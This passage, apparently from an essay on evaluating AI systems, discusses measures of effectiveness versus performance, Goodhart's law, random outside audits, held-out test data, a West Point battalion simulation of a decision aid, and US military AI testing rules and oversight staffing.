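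One indicator can support several measures, which saves effort in collecting data but makes the result ambiguous. In the committee's example, fewer and shorter radio calls within a squad could be evidence of better shared awareness, better training or a better-designed radio network. At the benefits agency, a fall in appeals could mean that decisions had improved or that people had given up. A survey of people who lost their benefit would help distinguish the two.

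### Choosing measures early and revising them

Ish and colleagues advise intelligence agencies to choose their metrics before anyone builds the system. Engineers optimise everything from the overall design to the balance between false alarms and misses for the metric the customer names. If the benefits agency noticed the underpayments only after delivery, it could change the threshold for flagging an award, but the software would still have learned to recognise overpayments.

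They also warn against requiring only that a system match human performance. That requirement sets a minimum in some cases, but the buyer cannot tell from it how much good the system will do or where to use it. Software that was as accurate as a caseworker could still be used on the wrong awards.

Choosing measures early costs money before it produces any results. The agency needs to know how many awards are too high and how many are too low, but its records don't contain this information, so caseworkers have to decide a sample of awards a second time. If each careful second decision takes three hours, a sample of 1,200 awards will take 3,600 hours, or about a year's work for two caseworkers.

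Ish and colleagues want users to keep assembling test data after deployment and to ask whether people still use the system as its designers expected. If managers at the agency began to suspend payments to everyone at the top of the list until a caseworker was free, a false alarm that once wasted a few hours of a caseworker's time could leave someone unable to pay the rent. The agency would then need a different measure and probably a much higher threshold, even though the software had not changed. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly recommends revising metrics repeatedly, because technical measures may not track performance in operations.

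Frequent changes to the measures make it hard to compare one year with the next, as the coalition found in Afghanistan. The agency can reduce this problem by reporting the old and new measures together for a year, though it then has to pay for both.

### Steps against manipulation

Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues (2022), in *Goodhart's Law*, a report from CNA, argue that measures of effectiveness are hard to collect but hard to manipulate, while measures of performance are easy to collect and easy to manipulate. They recommend using measures of effectiveness wherever feasible, along with several other steps. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, discusses the drawbacks of many such steps. The table applies the main steps to the benefits agency.

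| Step | At the benefits agency | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generate new data instead of reusing old records | Auditors decide a random sample of awards again | Staff time |
| Use data from outside the organisation | The auditors work for another body | Outsiders need access to private files |
| Settle definitions that are hard to manipulate | An award is "wrong" if it differs from the legal amount by more than $10 a month | The definition may go out of date |
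| Collect data secretly or afterwards | Auditors pick awards only after the month's reviews are over | Feedback comes late, and secrecy can damage trust |
| Measure every relevant characteristic | The agency also tracks delays, appeals and people who stop replying | Someone has to work out how people could game each new measure |
| Vary the measures at random | The weight on each measure changes from year to year | Staff may find this unfair and lose motivation |
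| Try to game the measure before using it | Caseworkers explain how they would raise the score dishonestly | Rules written to stop them can also stop useful initiative |

Several measures can check one another only if people cannot exploit them all in the same way. Manheim gives the example of a school that adds tests in more subjects, which does nothing about cheating and takes up more teaching time. If all the agency's measures came from caseworkers' own records, a caseworker could improve most of them at once by logging every missing reply as a corrected error.

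Stumborg and colleagues also tell employers to train analysts in the difference between measures of performance and measures of effectiveness, and to pursue the questions that matter even when data are already available for easier ones. They admit that this burdens project managers who are short of money and time. The harm from skipping a step comes later, and people may not recognise it. They therefore suggest building the checks into something the organisation already has to do, such as peer review.

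### Outcomes kept out of training

If the software trains on likes, clicks or past corrections, the agency needs at least one measure that isn't used to train it. Suppose that each month, after the ordinary reviews, auditors draw 100 awards at random from all 10,000 and decide them again. Neither the software's engineers nor the caseworkers know in advance which awards the auditors will draw.

This takes up 100 of the 1,000 reviews. If caseworkers still find errors in one in four of the other 900, they will correct 225 awards instead of 250. The auditors will find about three more errors, so the agency will correct about 22 fewer awards a month, a fall of 9%.

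The audit is also slow. About 2.75% of awards are still wrong after the reviews, so a month's sample of 100 contains only two or three errors, too few to tell much. A full year's sample of 1,200 gives the error rate to within about one percentage point, which is enough to detect a large rise in errors but not an improvement of half a point.

The audit also does not show what caused a change in the error rate, which might fall because the government simplified the rules. To measure the software's effect, the agency could let it rank a randomly chosen half of the awards, let the old method rank the other half, and audit both. If the old method was no better than a random choice, it would leave about 4.55% of awards wrong, a gap of 1.8 points between the halves. But a year's audit would include only 600 awards from each half, so chance alone would produce a gap of this size about one time in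 ten. The agency would need a larger audit or a second year, during which half the claimants would continue to get the worse method.

If an agency cannot assign cases at random, McCormick suggests a quasi-experiment, in which analysts have less control over the conditions. For example, the agency could introduce the software in some offices first and compare them with the others, though the two groups might differ in other ways.

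*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners about randomised trials of people working with AI. The remedies it reports include standard task libraries and test infrastructure that tracks versions. Tracking matters because a supplier may update its model during a trial, and the result would then describe a mixture of two versions.

### A battalion in a simulation

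A simulation can approximate fighting the same battle with and without a decision aid, which is impossible in real combat. *An Analytic Framework for Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Automation*, a US Military Academy at West Point study by Mitchell, Sheffield and colleagues, simulated a battalion that had to clear a defended village so that its brigade could seize an airstrip. The researchers first consulted 32 experts and built a hierarchy of objectives. Decision-makers then compared the objectives in pairs, and a standard method turned the comparisons into weights. If there were only two objectives and one mattered three times as much as the other, their weights would be 0.75 and 0.25.

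They ran the battle 30 times without the aid and 30 times with it, and combined the results into a mission effectiveness score.

| Average result | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly losses | 238 | 233 |
| Enemy killed | 112 | 106 |
| Minutes to reach mission goals | 359 | 353 |
| Minutes before the enemy detected the battalion | 580 | 569 |
| Minutes to detect the enemy | 451 | 449 |
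| Minutes from detecting a target to firing at it | 11 | 7.7 |
| Mission effectiveness score | 39.6 | 43.7 |

The average score rose by 10%, but the median fell from 39.9 to 39.7. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that AI decision aids generally improved effectiveness in this scenario.

No AI took part in the simulation, so the results do not show that a real decision aid would help. The simulation software could not easily run an outside algorithm, so the researchers represented the aid by its supposed benefits. They raised the battalion's top speed from about 4 to 89 kilometres an hour, and added reconnaissance by one company and more support from another. The comparison therefore shows what might happen if a decision aid let a battalion operate this way. Whether any real aid would do so is what most needs testing.

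The differences are also small. Friendly losses varied so much between runs that more than half the time, chance alone would produce an average gap of five or more. The time from detection to firing, a measure of performance, had the largest proportional change. Its median barely moved, so a few very slow runs probably explain most of the change in the average.

The choice of criteria is also a problem. The score rises with the number of enemy dead, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the faster battalion lost points because it had less time to shoot. The mission included taking the village without significant damage to buildings, but none of the six measures in the table covers building damage. Where the simulation produced no usable data for an objective, the researchers gave both versions the same values.

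The general approach is still useful. It starts from a mission, defines success and compares two cases that differ in a known way. A later study could keep that structure and have real officers use a working decision aid in a simulated battle.

### US rules for testing military AI

The US Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how the military should test AI systems for operational effectiveness. Testers measure a model's accuracy, precision and recall, then test it inside the complete system with the people who will use it. They must find out whether users can predict what the system will do and whether they notice when it behaves unexpectedly. Programme managers must also decide in advance what will trigger new tests after the system enters service. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers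 the earlier tests during development.

The manual includes a military version of the withheld audit. Developers and testers share one set of test data, but testers keep a second set that developers never see. This second set must share no items with the training data and must include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs. Testers are supposed to keep adding to it over the system's life.

The manual uses "effectiveness" in its engineering sense, so a system that ranks targets could pass every test in the manual even if the strikes it recommends do nothing to end a war. The December 2024 version also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature, so it does not cover language models like the one the military added to Maven.

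Congress has ordered a broader framework. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, section 1533 of that law requires department-wide performance standards and testing procedures for AI models. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives June 2027 as the deadline for the framework. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) reports that the department must assess its major AI systems by 2028.

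In a January 2026 strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, ordered officials to make the latest AI models available within 30 days of their public release. It also created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, including testing requirements. The department asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", arguing that commercial models improve so quickly that a slow process leaves soldiers with outdated ones, and that field trials can produce feedback within days. Field trials could provide good evidence of effectiveness, but the monthly metrics the strategy requires include deployment speed and the length of operational cycles, which are measures of performance.

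The office responsible for independent operational testing has shrunk. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in May 2025 the defense secretary ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, although the number had recovered to 45 by September. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later, partly because some programmes had finished testing or ended. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that staff warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, though Military Times notes that the auditors did not confirm any such case.

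The division that oversees responsible use of AI is also short of staff. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By then the department had reported 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* accepts that many of the old barriers should have been removed, but argues that nobody at the Pentagon can now evaluate generative AI on the scale required. In Army tests reported as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven may have improved greatly since, but the article reports that the Pentagon has no independent way to check. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 called for standard test methods but did not fund the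 work or name an office to take charge of assurance.

### Correcting actions and correcting goals

The management scholar Chris Argyris distinguished two kinds of correction in "Double Loop Learning in Organizations", a 1977 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. A thermostat set to 68 degrees turns on the heat when the room gets colder than that. Argyris called this single-loop learning, because it corrects an action without changing the goal. A thermostat that could also evaluate whether 68 degrees was the right setting would be capable of double-loop learning.

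Most maintenance of automated systems is single-loop. If the benefits agency's software starts finding fewer overpayments, the agency might retrain it, move the threshold or give caseworkers more time. All of these could improve how well the agency finds overpayments and still leave 190 people a month underpaid. Double-loop learning would mean asking why the agency was looking only for overpayments. Wohlstetter's team did something similar when it changed the Air Force's question about bomber bases.

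Training from feedback is also single-loop, because the feedback signal stays the same until engineers change it. A language model might be able to point out that the signal is poor, but it has no authority to replace it, and a model trained hard on that signal may be a bad judge of it. People therefore have to be involved in the second loop, where the signal itself is reviewed and changed.

The people who can change an objective may not hear that it needs changing. Argyris described a company that lost more than $100 million on a product, although several employees had known for years that it was a failure. An agency can make such news harder to ignore by deciding in advance which results will trigger a review of its goals. For example, it could require a review if caseworkers find more errors for a year but the audit shows that the share of wrong awards hasn't fallen. The review should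 include someone who can change the objective, since a software team can only change the software.

Revising goals is also risky, because an organisation that misses a target can claim it wanted something else all along. If the agency changes its goal, it should publish the reason and keep reporting results against the old goal for a while.

### When the outcome becomes a target

One objection is that measures of effectiveness only postpone the problem Goodhart's law describes. Suppose the agency starts to pay managers a bonus for a low audited error rate. The measure of effectiveness has become a target, so the law should apply to it too. The agency could add a second audit to check the first, but if it later attaches a bonus to that one as well, it will need a third.

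Organisations tend to turn measures into targets. Manheim describes a phonics test for young pupils in Britain that researchers had found useful for identifying children at risk of reading problems. It soon became a way to grade teachers and schools. The same may happen with the Department of War's strategy, which requires metrics for how much people use each AI system and for its "mission impact", and says that future funding will depend mainly on them. Usage is a reasonable indicator, since an unused system has no benefit. But once funding depends on it, a programme has a reason to raise usage by ordering staff to log in. Mission impact is closer to the real aim, but a programme that wants funding will probably be optimistic if it reports its own impact.

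Several of the safeguards only delay this. Secrecy eventually fails because people can infer a measure from who gets rewarded. Extra measures make gaming more laborious, and a new source of data works until people learn its weaknesses. Even test data withheld from developers become less reliable if an organisation keeps using the results to choose between systems. Suppose the agency tries ten versions of its software that all leave 2.75% of awards wrong, and audits 1,200 awards for each. By luck alone, the best of the ten will appear to leave only about 2.0% wrong, but a fresh sample would show about 2.75%.

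A random audit by outsiders is much harder to game, provided the auditors draw a new sample each time. Even managers who know exactly how the audit works cannot tell which awards the auditors will check. They cannot improve the result by taking extra care over a few cases or by changing their own records, so the easiest way left may be to get more awards right. If so, making the audit result a target does little harm, because raising the score takes nearly the same work as achieving the aim.

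But the two can still differ. If the auditors sample only awards, managers could reduce the error rate by refusing difficult claims, so the auditors must sample refusals as well. A new sample also cannot reveal a mistake the auditors make every time. If they always misread one rule, software trained on their past decisions will repeat the mistake and still do well on the next audit. Keeping audit results out of training is therefore safer, even when the auditors draw new cases each month.

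A comparison group guards against the agency taking credit for an improvement that had another cause. It does not stop anyone from gaming the outcome measured in both groups.

The agency can also reduce the pressure on a measure by asking for an acceptable level instead of the best possible one. If managers earn the bonus at 3% and nothing extra for reaching 2%, they have less reason to refuse doubtful claims. This only partly solves the problem. Manheim warns that people can become complacent once they reach such a level, and that a limit can itself become a target. When regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines began scheduling crews as close to the cap as possible.

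An audit of claims can't count people who never applied because the form was too difficult. The agency could measure them with a household survey, but its measures would always leave something else out, and adding another score can't resolve that part of the objection. Claimants, caseworkers and elected officials need a way to argue that the agency is pursuing the wrong goal, and someone needs the authority to change it. That person may still choose badly. A minister who cares only about recovering money can read the underpayment figures and do nothing, but if the agency publishes them, other people can object.
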